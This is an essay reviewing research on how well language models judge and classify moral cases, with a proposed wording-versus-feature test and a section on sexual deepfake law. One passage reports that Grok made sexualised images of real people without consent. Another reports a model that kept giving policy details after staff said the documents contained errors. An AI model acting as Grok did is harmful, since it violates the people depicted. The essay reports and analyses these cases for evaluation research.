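In longer stories, irrelevant details affect models' judgements less if they are neutral and minor. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways meant to preserve the conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then decided whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault.

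The models changed 7.5% of their verdicts after edits that removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added a remark about the weather. They also changed about 8% of their verdicts when given the same post again, so these edits had no clear effect.

Other changes added persuasive remarks, which altered 10.8% of verdicts. Across all the posts, narrators who justified themselves received slightly more blame. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea when caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody, but three blamed him when the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was the asshole.

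Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changing a story's point of view altered 24.3% of models' verdicts. They take this as evidence that models treat the narrator's perspective as morally informative, but much of the effect may come from how the question was asked. Verdicts changed in 27.3% of cases when the story moved to the third person, but also in 21.3% of cases when it stayed in the first person and only the forum's jargon was removed. For example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" The models also received different instructions for each format.

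Changing the question alone had effects of about the same size. On unaltered posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the model had to explain itself before giving a verdict, and 22.5% changed when the same instructions moved from the user's message to the *system prompt*, the text in which a developer tells a model how to behave. When the researchers gave the model only the post, without instructions, 55% of verdicts changed. The models blamed the narrator in 9.2% of these answers and gave no verdict in 21%. When they had to choose a verdict, they blamed the narrator in 38.2% of cases.

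The 55% is somewhat uncertain, because another model sorted each free answer into one of five verdicts. When two people did the same for a sample of answers, they agreed only 66% of the time. They agreed 89% of the time on the simpler question of whether the narrator was at fault, so the fall in blame is probably real. Free answers are also closest to what chatbot users see, so someone who asks a chatbot about a prank with a cloned voice may get sympathetic advice from a model that would call the prank wrong in a benchmark.

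Four models designed to reason at length, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, were not much steadier, changing 19.4% of their verdicts. They rechecked their conclusions most often in cases where their verdicts were least stable, presumably because those cases were harder.

Models changed their verdicts more often in ambiguous cases. When the researchers altered a post, verdicts that blamed nobody changed 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed only the other party. Verdicts were also more likely to change if the model had given inconsistent answers on repeated runs. Novel acts are likely to be ambiguous in this sense, so a single answer about one deserves less trust than a single answer about burglary.

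Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not measure how often people would change their minds about the rewritten posts. They also acknowledge that changing the point of view can subtly alter who seems responsible or what someone seems to have intended. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore have been reasonable.

### Picking out what matters in a cluttered case

In most tests, the test writer has already picked out the details that matter. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) points out that the typical test case leaves out irrelevant details, uses verbs such as "steal", "lie" and "save", and ends with a direct question. Those verbs already classify the act for the model. A description of a novel act often has no such verb, or has one that someone chose to favour a particular classification.

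Kilov and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in both of their experiments. In the first, the models and members of the public answered questions about 12 published cases. They named the morally relevant features, weighed them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 people compared pairs of answers without knowing that some came from models. No model did worse than the public on any of these five skills, and GPT-4o did better on four.

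The second experiment used 12 new cases drawn from an unpublished collection. The researchers removed loaded language and included irrelevant facts. Three models now did worse than the public at picking out which features mattered. Based on the estimates, assessors would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the public's about 41% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash's 45% and DeepSeek V3's 47%. Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing the features. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as the public, and none of the six models was significantly worse at explaining why a feature mattered or at reaching a conclusion.

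This experiment is probably the most relevant of these to novel acts, because it tested whether models could find the important facts without a label to guide them. Performance was modestly lower on the second set of cases. The clutter in those cases may have caused the drop, but they were also new, and the models may have done better on the first set because it was in their training data.

The comparison also favoured people, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. In the second experiment, professional philosophers did no better than the public. Either training in moral philosophy does not help with such cases, or the assessors could not recognise a better analysis, which would also make their preferences weaker evidence about the models.

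All six models are now old. Without a repeat of the experiment, nobody can say how much better current models are at this task.

### Reasons that do not match choices

A model's explanation does not necessarily show which detail decided its verdict, because explanations and verdicts can vary independently. When Shaw and colleagues put distracting texts, such as one about a drunk man, before Reddit posts, the verdicts shifted by up to 28 percentage points. The moral values mentioned in the models' explanations did not vary significantly, so a reader of those explanations would have had no sign that the distracting texts had affected the verdicts.

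In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for mismatches between models' reasons and their choices. They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas. In one, a man named Heinz considers stealing a drug that his dying wife needs but he cannot afford. Other models sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following rules and laws, to applying universal principles.

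About 86% of the models' answers fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% of people's answers. The models used this elevated style regardless of the dilemma or the wording of the prompt. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" and suggest that models learned it because human raters reward it during training.

Most models' reasons broadly agreed with their choices. The overall association was 0.61, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. A few models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave reasons from the top stages for choices that the researchers linked to lower stages. The gap was smallest in the largest models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek R1.

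The mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, not choices. A person at almost any stage can argue that Heinz should or should not steal the drug, so linking a choice to a stage requires a further judgement. The classic dilemmas are also a poor test of fresh reasoning, because textbooks have discussed them for decades. The mismatch would be clearer if a model explained that a cloned voicemail is wrong because it deceives the listener, and then classified it as theft.

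### Arguing well and judging well

If models' reasons are unreliable, developers could try training the models to argue better. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, did this with Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables* and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both duties in any of them. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, each time following an assigned ethical theory such as utilitarianism. It then compared the arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded it for writing the ones it had judged better.

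The trained model sounded more certain, using "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. It also became more consistent. When the researchers reversed the order of the two options in an ambiguous dilemma, the model changed its choice in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%.

The model's judgement did not improve in the same way. The researchers presented everyday conflicts from both sides and counted how often the model agreed with whoever was telling the story. It did so in 44.0% of cases after training, compared with 45.3% before. It accepted a user's questionable framing in 7.5% of posts, up from 5.2%. Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

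The fable result is somewhat relevant to analogy, like the tests with proverb stories, but the drop was small and the researchers trained only one small model. Putting four carefully chosen examples in the original model's prompt required no further training and worked better in some ways. With those examples, the model changed its choice in only 2.1% of reversed dilemmas, agreed with both sides in 26.8% of conflicts, and accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts.

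Their main conclusion, that consistent answers can still be wrong, holds for models of any size. A model that always misclassified the theft of game gold as hacking would pass any test that only reordered the options. A model that sided with every narrator would instead be inconsistent. It might tell the person who emptied a game account that he had only moved some data, and tell the player that she had been robbed.

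### Expert checklists and a reply

Researchers can also find out which details a model takes into account by comparing its reasoning with a list written by experts. Chiu and colleagues did this in *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral scenarios. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about the scenarios. Each criterion was weighted by importance, and some described mistakes to avoid. A language model then checked which criteria each answer met.

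Across 14 models, the reasoning met 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but 52.7% of those for identifying relevant considerations. For criteria about weighing considerations, the paper's table gives an average of 47.9%, but its text gives 41.5%. Larger models did not reliably score higher than smaller ones, and scores were almost unrelated to results on mathematics and coding tests.

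Some scenarios concern new technology. In one about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that students who rely on a tutor may think less independently and so play worse in an upcoming tournament. However, the criteria measure whether a model notices and weighs such points, not how it classifies wrongs.

The low scores are weaker evidence of poor reasoning than they appear. When experts wrote what they considered high-quality answers to 30 of the scenarios, those answers averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, because nobody includes every relevant point in about 500 words. The main results are also based on grades for the models' reasoning traces, not their final answers. For closed models such as Gemini, the traces were usually summaries, and a short summary has less room to meet the grading criteria.

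Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the comparison was unfair because the experts had to list every important consideration, while the models only had to discuss the case. They asked models to make the same kind of list for 100 of the scenarios, then checked how much of each expert list the model's list covered. Lazar had also worked on the study of cluttered cases.

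| Model | Share of the expert list covered when the model wrote its own list | Score for an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar also found that the models' lists contained many points that the experts missed. In 100 scenarios chosen to favour the experts, they counted 2.26 such points for every point that only an expert made. GPT-5.4 helped with this count and had the highest ratio of any model, at 4.44, so it may have favoured its own lists. 44% of the expert lists broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general, and rewriting those lists raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

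The reply is good evidence that a model can be aware of a point it leaves out of an ordinary answer. It is weaker evidence of good judgement, because the smallest models covered nearly as much of the expert lists as the largest. Llama 3.2 3B covered 81.2%, yet in Shaw and colleagues' experiment a model of the same name and size became much less likely to choose the plainly right action when a neutral story came first. Longer lists are also more likely to include an expert's point.

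Zhu and Lazar distinguish between knowing the relevant considerations and organising them into a sound answer. Classification depends on the second ability. Asked about a cloned voice, a model could list deception, consent, reputation and lost earnings without identifying which of them makes the act wrong. The list would give reasons to call the act fraud, impersonation or a violation of the right of publicity, but no reason to choose one of those names over another.

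## How to test whether a moral analogy is principled

To test whether a model has identified what makes an act wrong, a tester needs a case that resembles an established wrong but lacks that feature. Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities proposed one in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026). An infertile man's father donates sperm so that the man and his wife can have a child. Like incest, the arrangement involves reproduction within a family, but nobody has sex with a relative, and the sperm and egg come from people who are not genetically related.

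### Performance and competence

Haas and colleagues distinguish *moral performance*, which means giving morally appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, which means giving them because of morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language from how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. For example, a tourist with a phrasebook can produce a perfect sentence without knowing any grammar.

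A model's answer alone does not show whether the model reasoned about a case or reproduced a pattern from its training text. Haas and colleagues call this the *facsimile problem*. A model that calls emptying a player's game account theft may have recognized that the player lost the gold in it, or it may have learned that the word "theft" often appears near words like "took" and "account". Either process gives the right answer about burglary, so a tester cannot distinguish them by asking about burglary.

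The philosopher Joshua May and his coauthors on the paper want different tests, according to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. Testers would write questions that models have not seen, then change relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Testers would also vary the format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. May does not think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

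### Good and bad answers about the sperm donation

A model that rejects the donation solely because it is incest is probably matching patterns, according to *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, a news report on the paper. The model would do better to notice that the usual reasons against incest mostly do not apply, and then look for reasons that do.

*Family members as gamete donors or gestational carriers* (2024), ethical guidance for fertility clinics from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, rates father-to-son sperm donation as having no genetic risk and a moderate level of coercion. Relatives who want a baby in the family might pressure the donor. The family relationships also become unusual, since the man who raises the child is also the child's genetic half-brother. A model could therefore have good reasons to oppose a particular donation,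 for example if the son had pressed his reluctant father into it.

Approval doesn't show competence either. A model might approve of the donation because it approves of nearly all fertility treatment, so testers also need a case with a different right answer. *Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford teaching slides by Moore and Gottlieb, offers two versions to compare. In one, the father insists on having sex with his son's wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents. These versions differ in several ways, so a model could tell them apart just by noticing the deception.

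ASRM's guidance contains a more closely matched pair of cases. A father may donate sperm to his daughter and her female partner if the partner provides the eggs. If the daughter provides them, ASRM considers the donation impermissible because the child would have the same genetic risks as a child of incest. Descriptions of the two cases can be identical except for whose eggs the clinic uses. A model that classifies by surface similarity to incest would probably treat them alike, while one that classifies by genetic risk would not.

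### Reasonable answers instead of one right answer

Specialists have disagreed about the father-to-son case. Live Science's *Family Ties* reports on a debate over such donations in the Netherlands, in which the bioethicist George Annas thought the researchers had acted irresponsibly. ASRM accepts donation from a parent to an adult child in limited situations. A test that marked only one verdict as correct would penalise a model for agreeing with one group of experts.

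This problem affects much of the field. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral abilities of language models between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 52 compared models' judgements with a reference answer, usually from crowdworkers or experts. Only 28 checked whether models judged similar cases consistently, and 10 checked whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference.

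They distrust reference answers partly because combining people's judgements can produce contradictions. Suppose three people agree that taking game gold is theft if and only if the gold is property and the player has lost it. Ann thinks both conditions are met and calls it theft. Ben thinks the gold is property but denies that the player has lost it, perhaps because the company can restore it. Carol thinks the player has lost it but denies that it is property. Most of them think the gold is property, most think the player lost it, and most think there was no theft. A model that accepted their rule and matched the majority on all three questions would contradict itself.

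Snoswell and colleagues would instead hold models to the standard people hold one another to in a society where they disagree about morality. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar situations consistently, and makes understandable mistakes. Two models could both meet this standard if one approved of the father's donation and the other opposed it because of the pressure on him. The second model would fail if it ignored the same pressure on a daughter donating eggs to her mother, where ASRM considers coercion more likely.

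Checking a model's consistency suits novel acts, because people have often not yet agreed on a verdict. But the tester has to decide which situations are morally similar, and people often disagree about that when the act is novel. If one person thinks copying a file is like taking a bicycle and another thinks it is like reading over someone's shoulder, they will also disagree about whether a model has been consistent.

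### A test with four versions of a case

Testers can avoid that dispute by stating the criterion in the question. Most of the court decisions on theft depended on deprivation, so testers can ask whether an act is theft in the sense that someone took an item and its holder no longer has it. The correct answer then depends only on the loss.

The test then independently varies whether the holder loses the item and what vocabulary describes the act. In some versions an employee of a game company moves a player's gold into his own account, and in others he copies a file of the player's map designs, which the player still has. Some versions use words like "stole" and "loot", while others use neutral terms like "transferred" and "duplicated". The tester gives the model each of the four combinations many times and records how often it answers yes.

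The rates below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| What happens | Rate of "yes" with stealing words | Rate of "yes" with neutral words |
|---|---|---|
| Gold moved, so the player loses it | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| File copied, so the player keeps it | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The *feature effect* is the average rate when the player loses the item minus the average rate when the player keeps it:

(0.95 + 0.60) / 2 − (0.70 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.775 − 0.375 = **0.40**

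The *wording effect* is the average rate with stealing words minus the average rate with neutral words:

(0.95 + 0.70) / 2 − (0.60 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.825 − 0.325 = **0.50**

A model that applied the criterion perfectly would have a feature effect of 1 and a wording effect of 0. The hypothetical model's classifications depend more on the wording than on the loss.

An ordinary test could easily miss this. People usually describe taking gold as stealing and copying a file as copying, so a tester who used only natural descriptions would compare 0.95 with 0.05 and conclude that the model was nearly perfect. The gap of 0.90 is the sum of the effects of the wording and the loss, but those two rates don't show how much each contributes. A model whose answers depended only on the loss could produce the same gap. Unusual combinations of wording and facts separate the two explanations. The model answers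 yes 70% of the time for the copied file described as stolen, but only 60% of the time for the gold described as transferred. When the wording and the facts conflict, its answers match the wording slightly more often.

The averages also hide that the loss raises the rate of "yes" by 0.55 with neutral words but by only 0.25 with stealing words. The model's answer seems to depend more on what happened when the description has not already named the wrong. Part of the difference may arise because 0.95 is close to the maximum, which leaves the rate little room to rise. Testers should therefore report all four rates as well as the two effects.

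### Making the comparison fair

A reader told that an employee "stole" some gold will infer that he had no permission, and perhaps that the player no longer has it. A model can reasonably infer the same. Every version should therefore state that the employee lacked permission and whether the player still has the gold, so that the test measures the influence of the word itself.

Gold and files also differ in ways other than whether the player loses them. A model might answer yes for the gold because it resembles money. Testers can check this by writing two versions for each item, one where the player loses it and one where the player keeps it. The employee could move the file out of the player's account instead of copying it, or create new gold for himself instead of taking the player's.

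The question may be too easy for strong models when the description states the loss outright. A harder version could include the account's balance before and after among other details about the game, so that the model would have to infer that the player had lost the gold. This would also test whether the model can find the relevant fact in a cluttered description, as in the experiment by Kilov and colleagues.

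A graded version could vary how much of the gold the player loses, from none to all. People may reasonably disagree about how large a loss must be to matter, but answers of yes at 20%, no at 60% and yes again at 100% would be hard to defend.

### A crossed experiment with nine models

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a similar design, but it measured what models chose to do rather than how they classified an act. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, played an AI agent in three invented workplaces. In one, the agent had to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who had already declined an upgrade because of her budget.

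The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario, keeping every morally relevant fact and every number the same. They also raised the stakes in five steps. For example, the extra cost to the customer rose from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension. They tested each model 100 times on each of the 25 combinations.

Paraphrasing alone changed how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points at a single level of stakes. For eight of the nine models, it changed the rate by more than 50 points in at least one scenario. Yet in 22 of the 27 model-scenario pairs, the rate stayed roughly constant or moved mainly in one direction as the stakes rose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the plan 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. A model can evidently respond to a relevant feature and still be very sensitive to wording, like the invented model.

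This affects how many texts a tester needs. If a model answers yes in 60 of 100 runs of one text, the standard error of that rate is about 0.05. More runs would make the rate for that text more precise, but another paraphrase could produce a very different rate. Libert and colleagues therefore measured how much the rates varied between paraphrases and subtracted the variation they would expect from chance. The theft test needs a similar measurement, with several paraphrases of each of the four versions. A wording effect of 0.50 would have to be clearly larger than the differences between neutrally worded paraphrases to be good evidence that words about stealing matter.

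Stability alone is also not enough. In another scenario, a customer of a financial company asked about its data policies, and the agent could either answer directly or link to the published policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly almost every time. In some versions, the legal team then explained that the internal documents contained errors, and the customer said they would rather read the policy online. The model still gave the details itself. Its choice was consistent, but it did not change when the reason for it no longer applied.

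Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models are "not currently the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply". Three scenarios are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The 99-point change was the worst case, and four models scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on the researchers' combined measure of competence in a scenario about a chemical spill.

### Checking the stated reason

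The four-version test shows what a model's answers depend on, but not whether its explanations are accurate. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 33 papers asked models for reasons, but none checked whether the model had reached its verdict for those reasons.

If testers ask another model to grade the reasons, that model would itself need to recognise which features of a case matter. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) points out that testers cannot assume the grader has this ability, which is the one being tested.

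A more direct check is to ask the model which change would reverse its answer, make that change, and give the model the revised case. If its reason for classifying the moving of the gold as theft is that the player lost it, the model should not classify the move as theft when the player keeps the gold. The revised case has to go into a new conversation, because an earlier answer in the same conversation may influence the new one.

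Models have been bad at predicting such reversals. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on simple predictions, such as whether someone of a given age and education earned over $50,000 a year. When asked for a change that would reverse their prediction, the models nearly always found one, but it was usually much larger than necessary. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to alter a house's features so that the model would predict a price above $1.5 million. In 46% of cases, it chose the largest house available, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

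The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would work. In the income task, the share of changes that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36% on average, because most were now too small. The models could reverse the prediction with an extreme change, but they could not reliably identify the point where their answers would switch. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) also found that models' revised questions often did not produce the intended answer.

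The same difficulty could arise with theft. A model might correctly report that its answer would change if the employee had never touched the account, but this wouldn't explain why the act was theft. Still, these were older models, and they had to find a threshold among numbers such as ages and floor areas. Naming a single fact, such as whether the player still has the gold, may be easier.

Testers can also suggest a change themselves. They could ask the model whether its answer would differ if the description said "transferred" instead of "stole", then make the substitution to check the prediction. For the invented model, the correct answer would often be yes. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes training models to answer questions of this form by predicting how removing a cue would affect their response.

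A wrong prediction is evidence that the model's explanation is unreliable, but its classification may still be sound. People often apply a grammatical rule correctly but explain it badly. Likewise, a model could have a feature effect close to 1 and still fail to identify loss as the deciding fact.

### Objections

The test assumes that theft is wrong because it deprives the owner of something. A model could reasonably classify unauthorised copying as theft under a different theory, such as that theft wrongs people by overriding their control of what is theirs. Putting the definition in the question avoids penalising such a model, but the test then measures only whether a model can apply a given criterion, and much of the difficulty with a novel act lies in choosing the criterion.

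Testers can study that choice by removing the definition, asking "Is this theft?", and varying several features. If they varied loss, permission, value and secrecy, with two settings for each, they would need 16 versions, or 32 with both vocabularies. They could then see which of these features affect the model's answer without assuming that any of them is the correct criterion.

The sperm donation case has the same problem, because whether a case lacks "what makes incest wrong" depends on why one thinks incest is wrong. The reason may be the genetic risk to children, the abuse of power within a family, the damage to family relationships, or some combination. Father-to-son donation is a convenient example partly because it lacks most of these features. When a father donates sperm to fertilise his daughter's own eggs, nobody has sex with a relative, but the genetic risk remains.

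Copying a file can be wrong without being theft. It may breach confidence or infringe copyright, and a model may answer yes to the theft question only because the copying is wrong. Testers should therefore ask separately whether the copying is wrong and whether it is theft. A model has done well if it answers that the copying is wrong but is a breach of confidence, not theft.

Wording affects people's judgments too, so a wording effect in a model means little without a human comparison. Even expert guidance gives some weight to appearances. ASRM's *Using family members as gamete donors or gestational carriers* (2017) notes that a brother's donation to his sister "gives strong impression of incest", and the 2024 version would still prohibit arrangements that "simulate incestuous unions". Psychologists have also found that people strongly condemn some harmless acts that break taboos. *Would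 ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* describes testing GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on such cases.

In the human comparison, each person should read only one version, because someone who sees both "stole" and "transferred" will guess the purpose of the test. If people showed the same effects as the invented model, 0.40 for the loss and 0.50 for the wording, the model would predict human answers well but identify deprivation poorly. Which matters more depends on whether a user wants to know what others will think or to determine whether the criterion applies.

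Published test cases also end up in training text. The father-to-son donation has now appeared in *Nature*, in the press and in teaching slides, so the training text of a model trained today may show what a good answer looks like. The case was not entirely new in 2026 either, since ASRM's 2017 guidance discussed fathers donating sperm to infertile sons. Snoswell and colleagues found that 66 of the 69 papers used fixed sets of cases, which can also end up in training text. A tester can limit the problem by judging what was new to a model using only text from before its training cutoff, or by publishing the test design and writing new cases for each test.

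New cases should also expose a model that has learned a shortcut from the old ones, such as "moving is theft and copying is not". Suppose someone copies a single-use gift card code from another person's email and spends it. The email still contains the code, so the description can accurately state that the person only copied it. But the code can't be used again, so the holder has lost its value. A model that relies on the word "copied" will classify the case as one in which nobody was deprived of anything.

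## Comparing a model's answer with the consensus that came later

If testers include the criterion for classifying an act in their question, they learn whether a model can apply it, but not whether the model would have chosen it. If people have since agreed on how to classify the act, testers can check the model's choice by comparing its answer with that consensus. They first have to establish what people agreed about. For example, people have settled some questions about sexual deepfakes (AI-generated sexual images or videos of real people) but not others.

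### From sharing to making

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit member who put celebrities' faces into pornographic films in 2017. Surveys have since found that people condemn both making and sharing such images without consent, but condemn sharing more. *Violation of my body* (2024) surveyed 315 people in the US about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves. Respondents strongly opposed making them and opposed sharing them even more, though some were more tolerant of people who merely looked for them. *It's still abuse* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026) surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, the UK and the US, who also judged an image made only for personal use less harshly than one made to distribute.

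Lawmakers also dealt with sharing first. In England and Wales, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share a sexual deepfake without consent. The Take It Down Act made sharing a federal crime in the US in May 2025, according to GovTech, but it does not punish someone who makes an image and keeps it. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to punish people who create a sexual deepfake and then make it publicly accessible.

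The UK Parliament went further in June 2025, when it passed a law making it an offence to create a sexual deepfake without consent. The offence has been in force in England and Wales since 6 February 2026. Sippy, Enock and colleagues note in *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) that critics had attacked an earlier proposal because prosecutors would have had to prove the maker's intent.

Meanwhile, the technology had made it harder to separate making an image from sharing it. In December 2025 xAI added image editing to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Users could reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to undress the person, and Grok would post the result in the same public thread. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated millions of sexualised images of real people within weeks. In early 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation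 of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain that someone previously had to find a tool, obtain a photo, generate an image in private and then post it elsewhere, whereas on X one public request did all of this. They examined about 50,000 conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok had produced an image, and estimated that about 3% contained a sexualised image of a real person made without consent. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets.

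A survey that asks separately about making and sharing does not fit an act that does both at once. Many of the requests were also borderline cases of "intimate image". Of the abusive conversations, 60.4% involved making clothes more revealing, and 42.2% involved removing clothes or increasing nudity. A law that defines intimate images by nudity might not cover the bunny suit in the paper's title.

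### Agreement that it is wrong, disagreement about what it is

People can agree that an act is harmful but disagree about how serious it is. *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2025 survey of 1,700 people in England and Wales, conducted for the police's chief scientific adviser. Of those surveyed, 92% agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, but most thought other crimes, such as having a phone stolen, were more harmful. About a quarter accepted or felt neutral about viewing, making, sharing or selling sexual deepfakes, even without the consent of the person shown. Only 14% knew of the existing laws on deepfakes, so a statute is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

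Classifications of non-consensual sexual deepfakes vary. Respondents in *Violation of my body* compared them to slander, fraud, assault and breach of privacy. English law treats both creating and sharing them as sexual offences. Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025) reported that 84% of Americans wanted protection, but the question was about unauthorised use of a person's "voice and visual likeness", so the classification as misuse of likeness came from the question's wording.

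Published accounts give different labels to a Danish bill against sharing realistic digital imitations of people. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, presented it in October 2026 after someone turned a picture of her into a video without her consent. According to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) (roughly, "Culture minister wants to ban sharing AI copies of people"), she wanted to secure a right to one's own body and voice, and hoped the law would take effect at New Year. The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026), which noted that parliament still had to approve the bill, described its aim as protecting privacy. World IP Review's *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill* classified it under personality rights, and Olson (2026), in *Denmark's unique deepfake law*, calls it a copyright-based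 tool for getting deepfakes taken down.

Classifying a sexual deepfake as copyright infringement can be effective, even if it seems odd. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 audit in which researchers reported sexual images to X. Reports of non-consensual sexual content led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints about such images led to fast removals. Lawmakers and victims may therefore choose a classification for its remedy, even if they don't think it explains the wrong. If a tester used Danish law as the answer key, a model that classed a sexual deepfake as abuse could score lower than one that classed it as infringement.

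### Images that nobody else will see

Philosophers disagree about why making a deepfake is wrong, most sharply over images that nobody shares. In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) discusses a case from the philosopher Carl Öhman in which someone uses a stranger's public photos to make a pornographic deepfake. The technology guarantees that the stranger will never find out and that nobody but the maker can ever see it.

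If deepfakes are wrong only because they harm people, this deepfake seems permissible, because its maker cannot blackmail the stranger or damage her reputation, and she will never feel distress about it. Öhman answers that pornographic deepfakes belong to a wider system that degrades women. Kirkpatrick accepts that this explains much about real cases, but thinks a rich, white, heterosexual man would also be wronged by a pornographic deepfake of himself.

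Other accounts seem to apply only when a deepfake is shared. Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins argue that distributing a deepfake tampers with a person's social identity, and conclude it is "not obvious" that someone who keeps one private does anything inherently wrong. Privacy also fits poorly, because the photos were already public and the deepfake reveals no true fact about the person.

Kirkpatrick argues that people have an interest in deciding who may do what with their face and voice, and that this interest matters even when nobody suffers. He compares the maker of a deepfake to a trespasser who leaves no trace, and also to a forger. Suppose you owe someone £50 and intend to pay, but he steals your chequebook and forges a cheque to himself for that amount. He receives only what you owed him, yet he wrongs you because he took a decision that was yours to make. Kirkpatrick thinks a deepfake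 maker similarly takes over a person's authority to decide what they do and appear in. Labelling the image as a deepfake doesn't remove that wrong, just as admitting to a forgery doesn't make it permissible.

He concedes that he cannot persuade someone who sees a private deepfake as a sexual fantasy made with better tools, which he calls an "intuition stalemate". He argues that drawing someone from memory is different because a drawing interprets a person, while a deepfake uses their biometric data as raw material. A photorealistic painting copied from the photos used for the deepfake would be a hard case for that distinction.

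The surveys do not settle the dispute. Respondents judged images kept private less harshly, as a harm account predicts, but still condemned them, as Kirkpatrick's account predicts. One person could support the English offence because they expect private images to leak, and another because they think the maker has no right to create them. A tester therefore has to decide whether to compare a model's answer with people's verdict, their view of its seriousness, their classification or their reasons, and for sexual deepfakes only the verdict is close to settled.

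### Repeating an answer or predicting it

The training data of a model trained in late 2026 probably covers the English offence and the Grok scandal, so the model may only be repeating that data when it classifies making a deepfake as a sexual offence. Researchers who use models for forecasting call this problem *look-ahead bias*. For example, a model that seems to predict a past stock market crash may only be repeating reports of the crash from its training data.

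Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that a modern model told to act as if its knowledge ended earlier can still use what it learned later, especially when the link to the question is indirect. A model asked to answer as if it were 2016 might avoid mentioning any deepfake law but still call the images abuse, because much of the later text about them uses that word.

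One remedy is to use cases that people settled after the model's training cutoff. The January 2026 ruling in *Lakeman* suits a model whose training data ends in 2025, provided the model cannot search the web. This works with strong current models, but suitable cases are scarce, and each one becomes useless for testing once it appears in newer models' training data.

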